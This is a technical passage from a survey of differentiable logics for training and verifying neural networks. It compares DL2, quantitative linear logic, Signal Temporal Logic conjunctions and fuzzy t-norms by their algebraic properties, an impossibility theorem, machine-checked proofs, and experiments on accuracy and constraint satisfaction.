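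A small DL2 loss at a single point does limit how far the property can fail there. If the loss of a conjunction is 0.01, no comparison in it fails by more than 0.01, because DL2 adds the losses of the comparisons. The bound is weaker for a disjunction, because DL2 multiplies the losses. A loss of 0.0001 for "A or B" guarantees only that at least one of the two fails by at most 0.01. The bound weakens further with more alternatives. For example, five alternatives that each fail by 0.1 have a combined loss of only 0.00001.

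Quantitative linear logic has no special value at which the loss matches the crisp property exactly, but it allows useful cut-offs. It translates "class j scores no more than class c" as the difference f_j − f_c and joins the comparisons with

(1/p) log Σ_j e^(p (f_j − f_c)),

where the "hardness" p is a positive number chosen by the user. In the robustness specification that Capucci and colleagues print, the sum runs over every class, including c itself. At p = 1 the formula is then the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

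This loss is always positive, even where the property holds by a wide margin. But if it is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class has a probability above one half and must score highest. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) means the true class has a probability below one tenth, so another class must score higher. Between the two cut-offs, the property may be true or false. Both cut-offs are inversely proportional to p, so at p = 10 they are 0.069 and 0.230. A positive loss can therefore show whether the property is true at a given input, but it does not make the search for the worst input any more certain.

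### Are near-misses failures?

Researchers disagree about whether the true-or-false property is the right standard. In continuous verification it is the standard, and Flinkow and colleagues train and verify with the same formula. Their strictest measure of success is verified satisfaction of the property. By this standard, the purpose of lowering the loss is to make the network satisfy the property, and the gaps they measure between attacks and proofs are shortcomings of the training method.

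Capucci and colleagues think that a yes-or-no notion of satisfaction can rarely match a real-valued loss. They use a robustness property that limits how far the output may move, |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ δ, where an engineer chooses δ. If δ is 0.1, a network whose output moves by 0.0999 passes and one whose output moves by 0.1001 fails, though the two are nearly identical. They argue that properties of networks mostly concern errors, distances and ratios, so the logic should record how far a property is from holding. Their adequacy theorem therefore links each value of the loss to a degree of satisfaction, for formulas without quantifiers over continuous regions.

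How much a near-miss matters depends on where the bound came from. The bound δ = 0.1 for an image classifier does not come from a physical limit, and a network that exceeds it by 0.0001 is probably no more dangerous than one that just meets it. For the car with the neural controller, however, the specification requires a certain combination of the readings and the controller's output to stay below 1.25, because sensor errors and wind can use up the other 1.75 of the 3 metres between the centre and the edge of the road. If the combination can reach 1.26, the car can reach 3.01 metres, off the road. Its next reading can then be 3.26, outside the range that the specification covers, so the proof guarantees nothing about later steps.

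The size of the violation is still useful to the engineers. From an excess of 0.01, they can infer that the proof would work again if they could show that the wind never shifts by more than 0.99 in one step, instead of 1. They would still have to prove that the revised property holds for every input in the range, which is a yes-or-no question.

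## Proofs about which properties one logic can combine

An engineer who writes "A and B" in a specification expects that writing the same requirement twice will change nothing, and that moving the brackets in "A and B and C" won't either. For training, the engineer also wants progress on either requirement to improve the value of the whole. No differentiable "and" has all three properties. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, noticed this conflict while designing rewards for robots, and later work on differentiable logics cites it as a no-go theorem.

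### The conflict and its proof

Let f(a, b) be the value of "A and B" when A has value a and B has value b. The three properties are:

- Idempotence: f(a, a) = a.
- Associativity: f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)).
- Shadow-lifting: wherever both conjuncts have the same value, f has a positive slope with respect to each of them.

The "shadow" in "shadow-lifting" is the effect of using the minimum, where the lowest conjunct hides any improvement in the others. Varnai and Dimarogonas require the slopes to be positive wherever all conjuncts have the same value, except at 0, which separates true from false on their scale.

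Suppose a differentiable f has all three properties. Fix a nonzero value a and write g(y) = f(a, y). Then

g(g(y)) = f(a, f(a, y)) = f(f(a, a), y) = f(a, y) = g(y).

So g leaves every value it produces unchanged. Since g(a) = a, differentiating both ends of this chain at y = a gives g′(a) · g′(a) = g′(a) by the chain rule, so g′(a) is either 0 or 1. Shadow-lifting rules out 0, so g′(a) = 1. The same argument with the inputs exchanged shows that the other slope is also 1. If both inputs rise from a by a small amount t, f therefore rises by about 2t. But by idempotence f(a + t, a + t) = a + t, a rise of only t, so no such f exists.

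Varnai and Dimarogonas compare a conjunction whose three conjuncts have values 1, 1 and 1 + ε with one whose conjuncts have values 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε. Idempotence and associativity let us merge equal conjuncts, so both conjunctions reduce to f(1, 1 + ε). But the second should have a higher value, because two of its conjuncts are improved instead of one.

The calculation also shows why the minimum has a kink. If f is commutative, its two slopes at (a, a) are equal, and idempotence makes them add up to 1, so each is ½. But idempotence and associativity together allow each slope to be only 0 or 1. So a commutative, idempotent and associative "and" can't be differentiable where its inputs are equal, even if shadow-lifting isn't required.

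A second conflict involves the true-or-false property. Suppose that values of 0 or more count as true and that "and" is sound, meaning that its sign always matches the correct truth value. If B is positive and A passes through 0, the conjunction must change sign with A, so by continuity it equals 0 when A does. This holds for every positive B, so when both values are 0, raising B alone has no effect, and neither does raising A alone. If "and" were differentiable there, its slope would be 0 in every direction, but idempotence requires it to rise at rate 1 when both inputs rise together. Varnai and Dimarogonas conclude that no "and" is sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere.

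The first half of that argument doesn't use idempotence, so any sound, differentiable "and" has zero gradient where both requirements are exactly at the threshold. A designer who wants a nonzero gradient there has to accept an "and" that either isn't differentiable at that point or sometimes gives the wrong verdict.

### The connective for Signal Temporal Logic

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. They worked in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), where a task might require a robot always to reach each of two regions within the next four seconds. "Always" is an "and" over moments in time, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. Negation flips the sign of a value, and "or" follows from "and" by De Morgan's law, so the designer only has to choose an "and", traditionally the minimum.

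Their replacement takes any number of values x₁, …, x_M at once. Let m be the smallest of them, and measure how far each value lies from m, relative to m:

d_i = (x_i − m)/m.

The formula depends on the sign of m:

- If m > 0, the conjunction is a weighted average of the x_i, with weights e^(−ν d_i).
- If m < 0, it is a weighted average of the numbers m·e^(d_i), with weights e^(ν d_i).
- If m = 0, it is 0.

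A larger ν > 0 gives the smallest value more weight in the average, and the result approaches the minimum as ν grows. When m < 0, every m·e^(d_i) is negative, so a requirement that holds by a wide margin cannot make the conjunction positive while another requirement fails.

For conjuncts at 1 and 2 with ν = 3, the weights are 1 and about 0.05, and the conjunction is 1.047. When all M conjuncts are equal, the conjunction has slope 1/M with respect to each. The connective is also sound and idempotent, and multiplying all the conjuncts by a positive number multiplies the result by the same number.

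This combination has a price. Near the threshold, soundness and smoothness force the conjunction to follow its lowest conjunct when the others are clearly positive. Because the connective ignores the overall scale, making the lowest value tiny compared with the others has the same effect as making the others huge compared with the lowest. So the conjunction of −1 and x must approach −1 as x grows without limit. It also equals −1 when x is −1, by idempotence, and it rises from there, by shadow-lifting. Somewhere in between it has to fall again. With ν = 3 the values are:

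| x | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL conjunction of −1 and x | −1 | −0.924 | −0.970 | −0.998 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If x rises from −0.6 to 1, the requirement it measures goes from false to true, but the value of the whole "and" gets worse. Training then pushes slightly against the improvement. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any "and" with their full list of properties behaves this way.

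The new connective was tested on a simulated robot with the two-region task. The learning algorithm doesn't use gradients. It tries random variations of the controller and moves towards those that score better, so shadow-lifting matters here because it lets partial progress show in the reward. Over 25 runs per setting, the new connective satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum. But when the robot had no feedback controller guiding it towards the regions, only 60% of runs with the new connective ended in a feasible solution, compared with 84% for the minimum. With weak guidance, both reached 100%. An earlier shadow-lifting alternative, built from arithmetic and geometric means, reached only 48% without guidance and 28% with weak guidance. One small task is limited evidence, but it shows that rewarding partial progress can lead a learner towards the wrong solution.

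### What each logic gives up

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL connective | yes | no | yes |
| QLL, finite hardness | up to a constant | yes | yes |

Of the logics in the table, only Gödel logic, which uses the minimum as its conjunction, satisfies both laws a logician would expect. The Łukasiewicz and Yager conjunctions are not idempotent, and they also lack shadow-lifting because their slopes are zero when the conjuncts are too far from true.

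Without idempotence, repeating a requirement changes the result. In DL2, if a specification includes a requirement twice and the network misses it by 0.3, the loss is 0.6 and the slopes double. The repetition thus has the same effect as doubling the requirement's weight. In product logic, a requirement with truth degree 0.7 contributes 0.49 when it appears twice.

Because the STL connective is not associative, its result depends on how the conjuncts are grouped. With ν = 3 and three conjuncts valued at 1, 1 and 2, joining all three at once gives 1.024, joining the two 1s first gives 1.047, and joining a 1 and the 2 first gives 1.022. A compiler that regroups a long conjunction would change the loss, so an STL-based loss needs a fixed convention, such as always joining the whole list in one step.

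The last column covers two definitions of shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas require positive slopes only where all conjuncts are equal. Flinkow and colleagues describe shadow-lifting as strict increase in every input, and they prove this stronger property for QLL. They also list the STL connective as shadow-lifting, but it does not have the stronger property, as the fall from −0.924 to −0.998 shows.

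### One syntax for all the logics, checked by machine

Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong because each logic originally had its own notation, range of values and set of connectives. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz and colleagues proposed a common syntax with types for Booleans, real numbers, vectors, indices and functions. Its formulas use connectives to combine comparisons between real numbers, which may be entries of a network's output. Each differentiable logic is then one way of assigning numbers to these formulas.

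Affeldt and colleagues put this framework into the Coq theorem prover in 2024, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) extends the work in the same prover, now called Rocq. Both versions leave out quantifiers, so the proofs concern formulas at given inputs. In the later version, the type of a formula records which connectives have a meaning in the chosen logic. DL2 has no numerical rule for negation, for example, so Rocq rejects a DL2 formula containing "not" before anyone can evaluate it.

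The 2026 version also compares the logics through residuated lattices, the standard algebraic structures behind fuzzy logic. A residuated lattice has two kinds of "and". The first is the minimum, which is paired with the maximum as "or". The second, written ⊙, is the t-norm in a fuzzy logic and addition in DL2, and has its own residual implication. The minimum cannot be shadow-lifting because it is idempotent and associative, so only ⊙ can provide a useful gradient.

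The Rocq proofs show that the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics and DL2 all form residuated lattices. The STL connective does not form one at any finite ν, but it does in the limit, where it becomes the minimum and stops being shadow-lifting. Double negation returns the original value in Łukasiewicz and Yager logic and under the STL rules. It does not in Gödel and product logic with the strict negation, where negating 0.5 gives 0 and negating 0 gives 1.

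DL2's place on the list depends on an implication that Fischer and colleagues did not include in it. This implication has loss max(c − a, 0), where a is the loss of the antecedent and c that of the consequent. If the antecedent has loss 0.2 and the consequent 0.5, the implication has loss 0.3, even though an implication with a false antecedent is true in classical logic. The theorem that DL2's loss is zero exactly when a formula holds therefore does not extend to formulas that use this connective. The original DL2 rewrites the implication as "not A, or C", which has loss 0 in this example.

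The Rocq development contains proofs that the product logic, DL2 and the STL connective satisfy shadow-lifting. The proofs that the other fuzzy logics lack it are on paper. The STL case was the hardest because the connective's slope at equal conjuncts is a limit in which numerator and denominator both go to zero. To handle it, the team had to formalise L'Hôpital's rule, which they contributed to Rocq's mathematical library.

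A third group of results concerns sequent calculi. A sequent calculus is a set of rules for deriving statements of the form "these premises entail that conclusion", and it is sound if every entailment it derives holds when the formulas are evaluated numerically. Logicians had already found sound calculi for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* adds calculi for DL2 and for the limit of the STL connective, with machine-checked soundness proofs. The paper considers a sound calculus unlikely for the STL connective at finite ν. This is plausible because the connective's value depends on how its arguments are bracketed, and a list of premises has no brackets.

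The formalisation exposed two kinds of error in earlier work. One was in the common syntax. To add comparisons to the fuzzy logics, the team had to scale them into [0,1]. Nobody had proved the scaling correct because it seemed obvious, and some of it was wrong. For example, dividing the difference of two numbers by their sum can give a value outside [0,1], as when "5 ≤ −4" gets 1 − 9/1 = −8. The 2026 definitions replace negative results with 0 and treat numbers that add up to 0 separately.

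The other error was in the proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that their connective is shadow-lifting. They worked out only the case where the minimum is negative and did not mention that the limits depend on L'Hôpital's rule. The connective is shadow-lifting, as they claimed, and the Rocq proof covers the missing cases.

### Quantitative linear logic

Each of the logics in these proofs had either good algebra or good gradients before anyone studied the other. Quantitative linear logic (QLL) is an attempt to get both from the start. Flinkow and colleagues begin with the quantities that machine learning already uses as losses, such as distances and cross-entropies. These combine by addition when they are independent, so the logic should use addition and operations that fit well with it. Losses range over the whole real line, from −∞ (as true as possible) to +∞ (as false as possible), and negation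 flips the sign.

The logical model is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic has two kinds of "and" because it treats formulas as resources that one can't copy or discard freely. In QLL, the "and" for independent statements is plain addition. The "and" that specifications normally need is a smooth version of the maximum, and its partner "or" is a smooth version of the minimum. For losses a and b,

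soft "and": (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

soft "or": −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

where p is the hardness. As p grows, these approach max(a, b) and min(a, b).

In the earlier robustness example, where two rivals beat the true class, the two comparisons have losses of 0.3 and 0.1. Their conjunction has these values and slopes:

| Hardness | Loss | Slope for the 0.3 | Slope for the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
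| p = 1 | 0.898 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| p = 5 | 0.363 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| p = 10 | 0.313 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| limit (maximum) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The slope for the loss a is e^(pa)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), the same formula that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. The two slopes are always positive and add up to 1. The larger violation has the larger slope, so training gives it more weight but still gives some to the other.

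The QLL loss still has nonzero slopes when the property holds. If the true class leads its two rivals by 0.3 and 0.5, the loss at p = 5 is −0.237, with slopes of 0.73 for the closer rival and 0.27 for the other. A search for violations can therefore raise this loss directly, without the negated formula that DL2 needs, and it moves mainly toward inputs that shrink the true class's lead over the closer rival.

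The impossibility theorem does not apply to QLL because QLL is not idempotent. Joining a statement to itself raises its loss from a to a + (log 2)/p, an increase of 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.07 at p = 10. This increase does not depend on a, so its derivative is zero and the two slopes at equal inputs still add up to 1. The theorem's proof replaces f(a, a) by a, which is not valid in QLL. Without that step, g no longer leaves its own values unchanged, and slopes of ½ become possible. Repeating a requirement still gives it extra influence, but it adds only a small fixed amount to the loss, whereas in DL2 it doubles the loss.

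Some familiar laws hold exactly. Both soft connectives are associative and commutative, and addition distributes over them. But "and" does not distribute over "or". If A, B and C all have loss 0 and p = 1, then "A and (B or C)" has loss 0.41, while "(A and B) or (A and C)" has loss 0. Moving brackets within a long conjunction therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, but expanding a formula by distributing "and" over "or" changes it.

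Although the slopes never vanish, they can be too small to be useful in practice. With p = 10, a violated comparison at 0.1 and a satisfied one at −2.9, the slope for the satisfied comparison is about 10⁻¹³. A high hardness brings the loss closer to the specification, but it also brings the gradient closer to the maximum's gradient, which QLL's designers set out to avoid.

A low hardness distorts the judgement of whether a formula is true. If losses of 0 or below count as true, a disjunction of two slightly false formulas, each with a loss of 0.1, should be false, and a conjunction of two slightly true formulas, each with a loss of −0.1, should be true.

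| Hardness | "Or" of two false statements | "And" of two true statements |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −0.59 (wrongly true) | 0.59 (wrongly false) |
| p = 5 | −0.04 (wrongly true) | 0.04 (wrongly false) |
| p = 10 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| limit | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The soft "or" of two equal losses a is a − (log 2)/p, so here its sign is right only when p exceeds about 6.9. With ten disjuncts at 0.1, p would have to exceed 23. The wrong sign does not stop training, since each of the two disjuncts keeps a slope of ½, but anyone who reads a negative loss as success would be misled. As the argument about the threshold showed, a differentiable "and" that always has the right sign has no gradient where both requirements are on the boundary. The soft "and" has slopes of ½ there, so it must sometimes have the wrong sign, as must any other smooth formula with a nonzero gradient at that point.

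The additive "and" is even riskier as a test of truth. If one statement holds with loss −5 and another fails with loss 3, their sum is −2, so a wide margin on one requirement outweighs a violation of the other. DL2 also adds losses, but its losses are never negative, so this can't happen. Flinkow and colleagues use the soft "and" in their experiments.

### Soundness, adequacy and the missing bound

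Three similar-sounding statements about QLL guarantee different things. One is a soundness theorem. Flinkow and colleagues proved that a formula without quantifiers is true in the Boolean sense exactly when its loss at infinite hardness is 0 or less. At infinite hardness, "and" takes the maximum of its parts' losses, which is 0 or less exactly when every part's loss is. Because any loss of 0 or less counts as true, rather than only 0 as in DL2's theorem, a network can satisfy a formula by a margin.

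Flinkow and colleagues call the proof trivial, partly because of how they define truth. They read "and" and "or" in the usual Boolean way, but they count an implication as true when the consequent's loss is no greater than the antecedent's, whether or not either statement holds. For example, at x = 2, both parts of "if x ≤ 5 then x ≤ 3" are true, with losses of −3 and −1. The implication is therefore classically true, but its QLL loss is −1 − (−3) = 2, so it counts as false. This does no harm in the robustness specifications, where implication mostly compares two numbers, but in a rule like "pedestrian implies person" it compares how strongly the network asserts the two statements.

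The adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues is about a different kind of truth, in which a statement can be provable to a degree, whereas in ordinary logic it either has a proof or does not. Each proof in their calculus has a validity, a number between 0 and infinity, and each rule specifies how to combine the validities of its premises. The provability of a statement is the supremum of the validities of its proofs.

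For example, the axiom "A entails A" has validity 1. Proving "A or A entails A" requires a proof for each disjunct, and the rule combines their validities u and v into (u^(−p) + v^(−p))^(−1/p). With u = v = 1 this is 2^(−1/p), or 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.93 at p = 10. The negative logarithms of these numbers, 0.69 and 0.07, are exactly the amounts by which the soft connectives deviate from idempotence. The error is therefore the same in the proof rules and the loss, as it should be if they are to describe the same logic.

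The theorem states that for a propositional specification with loss ℓ,

provability = e^(−ℓ),

given a set of assumptions that encodes the particular verification problem. A loss of 0 corresponds to provability 1, a loss of 0.1 to about 0.90 and a loss of −0.3 to about 1.35. So every value of the loss has a logical meaning, and lowering the loss always makes the specification more provable. Capucci and colleagues present this as the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic. Because it matches the loss to a graded notion of proof, it does not turn a loss of 0.1 into a guarantee that a yes-or-no property holds.

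Several results support treating these graded proofs as proofs. Capucci and colleagues prove cut-elimination, which means that proofs never need intermediate lemmas, and so a statement's provability can be computed from finitely many proofs. They also show that a statement is provable in a standard fragment of linear logic exactly when its provability in QLL is positive. As p grows, provability in QLL converges to its value at infinite hardness.

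If we convert each loss a into a truth value A = e^(−a), the soft "or" becomes (A^p + B^p)^(1/p), which is the older Yager "or" without its cut-off at 1. Removing the cut-off provides a gradient where the Yager "or" had none, as it does for the Yager t-norm.

Engineers would most like a bound that lets them infer the crisp property from a loss measured on test data. Flinkow and colleagues state that they do not have one. At a single input, any formula that joins N comparisons with "and" and "or" has cut-offs like the earlier ones for robustness, because its loss at hardness p differs from its loss at infinite hardness by at most (log N)/p.

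But evaluating the formula directly would already settle whether it holds for a single input. The hard part is showing that it holds for all inputs in a region, which neither QLL theorem covers. Flinkow and colleagues expect that a bound would require a version of QLL with quantifiers, and they acknowledge that DL2's language is ahead in this respect. Even with such a bound, an attack would underestimate the worst loss in the region.

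### Starting from the algebra or from the gradients

The argument for the established fuzzy logics is that their laws have been known for decades. A compiler can therefore simplify a formula by steps known to preserve its value, and an engineer can use sound proof rules to derive one truth degree from others. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* argues that experiments alone can't provide a principled way to choose a logic. Of the logics it surveys, only the product logic and DL2 combine a residuated lattice, shadow-lifting and a sound calculus. Neither is idempotent, and the product logic's gradient shrinks when several conjuncts are badly violated.

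Researchers who design operators for optimisation can reply that the loss only has to train the network. The verifier uses the crisp formula, so a loss that breaks a logical law can waste training time but can't produce a false proof. On this view, Varnai and Dimarogonas were right to drop associativity, because an engineer can join each list of requirements in a single step, and then the loss doesn't depend on where the brackets go. This argument is weaker when the specification is long and a compiler rearranges it, because the engineer then can't easily tell which version of the formula the network trained on.

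QLL narrows the dispute because it keeps associativity and most of the algebra, and its connectives are still smooth with positive slopes. It is less clear whether those properties make a logic train well. Flinkow and colleagues interpret their experiments as support for shadow-lifting, but the product logic is also shadow-lifting and did about as badly under verification as the other fuzzy logics they tested. They acknowledge that the range of the loss could explain some of the difference. QLL and the STL connective both use the whole real line, so comparing them with the fuzzy logics changes both the range and the connectives.

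## Experiments on accuracy and on learning from few labels

Training experiments can test whether an operator's algebraic properties or its slopes matter in practice. The simplest experiments measure prediction accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and constraint accuracy, which is the share of test inputs (or pairs of inputs) on which it obeys the rule. Both are measured without searching for inputs that violate the rule.

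### Handwritten digits with one label in a hundred

Van Krieken and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of 1% of the training images, about 600, and applied logical rules to the other 99%. A network trained on the labels alone classified 95.2% of the test digits correctly, so a logic was useful only if it raised accuracy above that figure.

One set of rules describes a relation "same" between two images. If both images are zeros, they show the same digit. If one is a zero and the two show the same digit, the other is a zero too. A second set describes pairs of images whose digits add up to nine. Every image has a partner, and the two digits in a pair must be a zero and a nine, or a one and an eight, and so on. The network learned "same" and "adds up to nine" partly from labelled pairs.

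This table gives the accuracy, in per cent, when all the operators came from a single t-norm:

| T-norm | "Same" rules, "not a, or c" | "Same" rules, residual implication | "Nine" rules, "not a, or c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Nilpotent minimum | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

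Only the product logic clearly beat the labels-only network. Most of the entries of 95.2 come from runs where the gradient of "for all" was zero throughout, so the rules had no effect. The comparison slightly favours the product logic, because its logical loss had a weight of 10, compared with 1 for the others.

They then fixed a mixture of operators and varied one at a time:

| Operator varied | Most accurate | Least accurate |
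|---|---|---|
| "For all" | log-product, 96.3 | Łukasiewicz, 78.2 |
| "There exists" | generalised mean with p = 1.5, 96.9 | maximum, 95.3 |
| "And" and "or" together | Łukasiewicz and Yager with p = 1.5, 97.0 | product, 20.3 |
| Implication | product "not a, or c", plain or sigmoidal, 96.3 | residual Gödel, 90.5 |

The Łukasiewicz operators ranked last as "for all" and tied for first as "and" and "or". This agrees with their calculated gradients, which are zero far more often when they combine a whole batch than when they combine two statements. Van Krieken and colleagues add that the capped "or" in the "nine" rule often reaches 1, which makes its gradient zero. That "or" is the rule's consequent, and in these runs only about 15% of the gradient on consequents was in the right direction, compared with more than 90% of the gradient on antecedents. Consequents received 31% of the total gradient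 with the Łukasiewicz operators and 46% with the product operators.

This doesn't fully explain why the product "and" and "or" dropped to 20.3%, since their pushes were right about as often as those of the Łukasiewicz operators. The same product connectives reached 96.1% when the other operators were also product operators, so the best operator for one connective evidently depends on those chosen for the others.

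The best result was 98.0% accuracy, with less than half the errors of the labels-only network. But that run differed from the earlier ones in using the mixed operators, both sets of rules, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Changing the optimiser alone raised accuracy with the sigmoidal implication from 96.3% to as much as 97.3% once its settings were tuned, a gain nearly as large as the product logic's advantage over using no rules.

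Even 98.0% was not competitive at the time. Van Krieken and colleagues cite Ladder Networks, a method that learns from unlabelled images without logical rules, which had reached 98.9% with only 100 labels. They meant their experiments to study operators, and a small, well-understood dataset is convenient for that. But results on such a dataset don't show how much the rules would help on a harder task.

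### logLTN against earlier operators

Badreddine and colleagues compared logLTN, which keeps every value in logarithms, with the product configuration that van Krieken and colleagues had recommended. They also included the "stable" configuration of Logic Tensor Networks, whose "for all" is the generalised mean of errors. They used three tasks:

- Clustering: divide 801 samples of gene activity into five groups, using only rules. Every sample belongs to some group, every group has a sample, and samples that lie close together share a group. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the five known cancer types and about 0 for random groups.
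- Addition: learn to read digits from the sums of two-digit numbers. For images that show 38 and 22, the only label is 60.
- Objects and parts: name the objects in photographs and determine which are parts of others, with labels for 5% of the training data. The rules state, for example, that a cap can be part of a bottle.

| Configuration | Clustering | Addition, 1,500 examples (%) | Addition, 15,000 examples (%) | Object types (%) | Violations of the part rules |
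|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 88.4 | 95.4 | 53.4 | 16,313 |
| Stable, p = 2 | 0.71 | 62.8 | 80.3 | 1.9 | 1,196 |
| Stable, p = 6 | 0.62 | 30.5 | 95.1 | 34.5 | 24,325 |
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.3 | 95.6 | 55.5 | 10,708 |

logLTN was best or close to best at every task, but its advantage over the product configuration varied. The two were practically equal at addition. In clustering, the product configuration ignored the rule that every group has a sample. That rule ranges over five groups and the others over hundreds of samples, so a "for all" that adds up logarithms gives it hardly any weight. When Badreddine and colleagues replaced the mean in logLTN's "for all" with a sum, its clustering score fell from 0.71 to 0.36.

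The stable configuration's averages combine very different results. On addition with 1,500 examples, the standard deviation across five runs was more than 30 percentage points for both values of p, so some runs learned the task and others failed. Replacing logLTN's smooth maximum with an ordinary maximum had a similar effect.

With p = 2, the stable configuration had by far the fewest rule violations but named only 1.9% of the object types correctly, so rule violations are a poor measure on their own. Badreddine and colleagues found that it assigned objects to types that few rules mention, such as "background", and predicted that no object was part of another. The knowledge base contained 57 general rules and only three formulas for the labelled examples, and an aggregator that tolerates exceptions could treat those three as the exceptions.

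Every configuration in the table uses rules, so the comparison ranks operators without measuring how much the rules add to the labels.

### DL2's original tests

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 in supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised training. Unsupervised training has no labels, so the constraints have to supply the training signal. In semi-supervised training, they report that DL2 could raise the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also report milder errors; for example, a network might mistake a boy for a man rather than a bicycle.

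For the supervised tests, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, quote these constraint accuracies:

| Rule | Dataset | Without DL2 (%) | With DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.5 | 98.36 |
| Similar classes score similarly | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 93.67 | 99.68 |
| Lipschitz condition | Fashion-MNIST | 5.62 | 99.78 |

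Networks trained the ordinary way already satisfied the robustness and similarity rules at most inputs, which left DL2 little to improve. DL2 had a large effect only on the Lipschitz condition. These figures cover only sampled inputs, so a network that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on 99.78% of sampled pairs can still break it for two points close to one of those pairs.

### How the weight λ changes the ranking

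In their 2023 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues made the task harder so that the rules could help. They trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST and 50% of CIFAR-10, and gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. Their main rule concerned similar classes. For instance, if the network gives "car" a score of at least 0.1, it should score "truck" at least as high as "dog".

Fischer and colleagues' original antecedent was "the highest-scoring class is car", which is either fully true or fully false. Nearly all fuzzy implications agree in those two cases, so the original rule could not have distinguished between the implications. The new antecedent compares two numbers and can be partly true. Flinkow and colleagues got truth degrees from comparisons by dividing the violation by the size of the numbers, so that "21 ≤ 20" is about as false as "21,000 ≤ 20,000". In DL2, the second violation is a thousand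 times as large as the first.

The table gives prediction accuracy, constraint accuracy and the weight λ of the logical loss:

| Logic or implication | Fashion-MNIST: prediction / constraint (%) | λ | CIFAR-10: prediction / constraint (%) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 77.6 / 84.3 | – | 79.1 / 48.7 | – |
| DL2 | 77.9 / 89.2 | 0.6 | 78.6 / 52.2 | 0.4 |
| Gödel, residual | 63.5 / 91.3 | 3 | 77.7 / 81.6 | 1.2 |
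| Gödel, "not a, or c" | 75.4 / 80.6 | 0.8 | 78.8 / 72.9 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6 / 97.3 | 4 | 76.1 / 87.8 | 6 |
| Product, residual | 67.3 / 95.5 | 3 | 74.8 / 88.7 | 10 |
| Product, "not a, or c" | 76.8 / 92.6 | 0.8 | 79.1 / 80.5 | 0.8 |
| The same, with squared degrees | 76.9 / 95.9 | 1 | 78.3 / 90.7 | 1.6 |
| c to the power a | 74.1 / 80.2 | 1 | 77.8 / 73.2 | 0.8 |

The variant with squared degrees, √(1 − a² + a²c²), gave the best combination of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it raised constraint accuracy by 42 points and lowered prediction accuracy by less than one point.

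The results of Flinkow and colleagues vary more than their summary suggests, which reports a large gain in constraint accuracy and a slight loss in prediction accuracy for every logic. On Fashion-MNIST, two implications lowered constraint accuracy, and three others lowered prediction accuracy by more than 10 points. Van Krieken and colleagues found that rules improved predictions, but here they mostly did not. One possible reason, which Flinkow and colleagues mention, is that these rules contain little information about the correct label. For example, knowing that trucks resemble cars doesn't help the network determine which of the two is in the picture.

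The ranking also depends heavily on λ. For each logic, dataset and rule, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 values from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the best combined accuracy. This took more than 300 training runs, and they call the approach infeasible for real applications. Shorter trial runs didn't reliably predict the best value for a full run, and accuracy rose and fell irregularly as λ increased, so they couldn't interpolate between tested values. They warn that with a poorly chosen λ, an implication expected to perform badly, such as the residual Gödel implication, can beat those expected to perform best.

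Two details suggest that even this search left the comparison between logics uncertain. The λ chosen for the residual product implication on CIFAR-10 was 10, the largest tried, so a larger one might have done better. The search also included λ = 0, which amounts to training without the rule, so the chosen setting should never have had a worse combined accuracy than the "no rule" network. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, both Gödel implications and "c to the power a" did worse. Repeated runs must vary a good deal, in which case differences of a point or two between logics mean little.

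A separate test compared conjunctions on German traffic signs. As in DL2's rule for "people", the constraint required the total probability of each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, to be very high or very low. Every logic raised constraint accuracy from 50% to between 74% and 78%. DL2 had the best combination of prediction and constraint accuracy by a small margin. The Gödel conjunction, which lacks shadow-lifting, had the lowest constraint accuracy but the highest prediction accuracy of the five.

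Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan published the full version of the comparison, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025. They added a search for counterexamples during training, which the preview had left out, and again found that training with any of the logics generally improved constraint satisfaction by a large amount. They also changed the objective to λ times the prediction loss plus (1 − λ) times the logical loss, so λ now lies between 0 and 1 but still has to be chosen.

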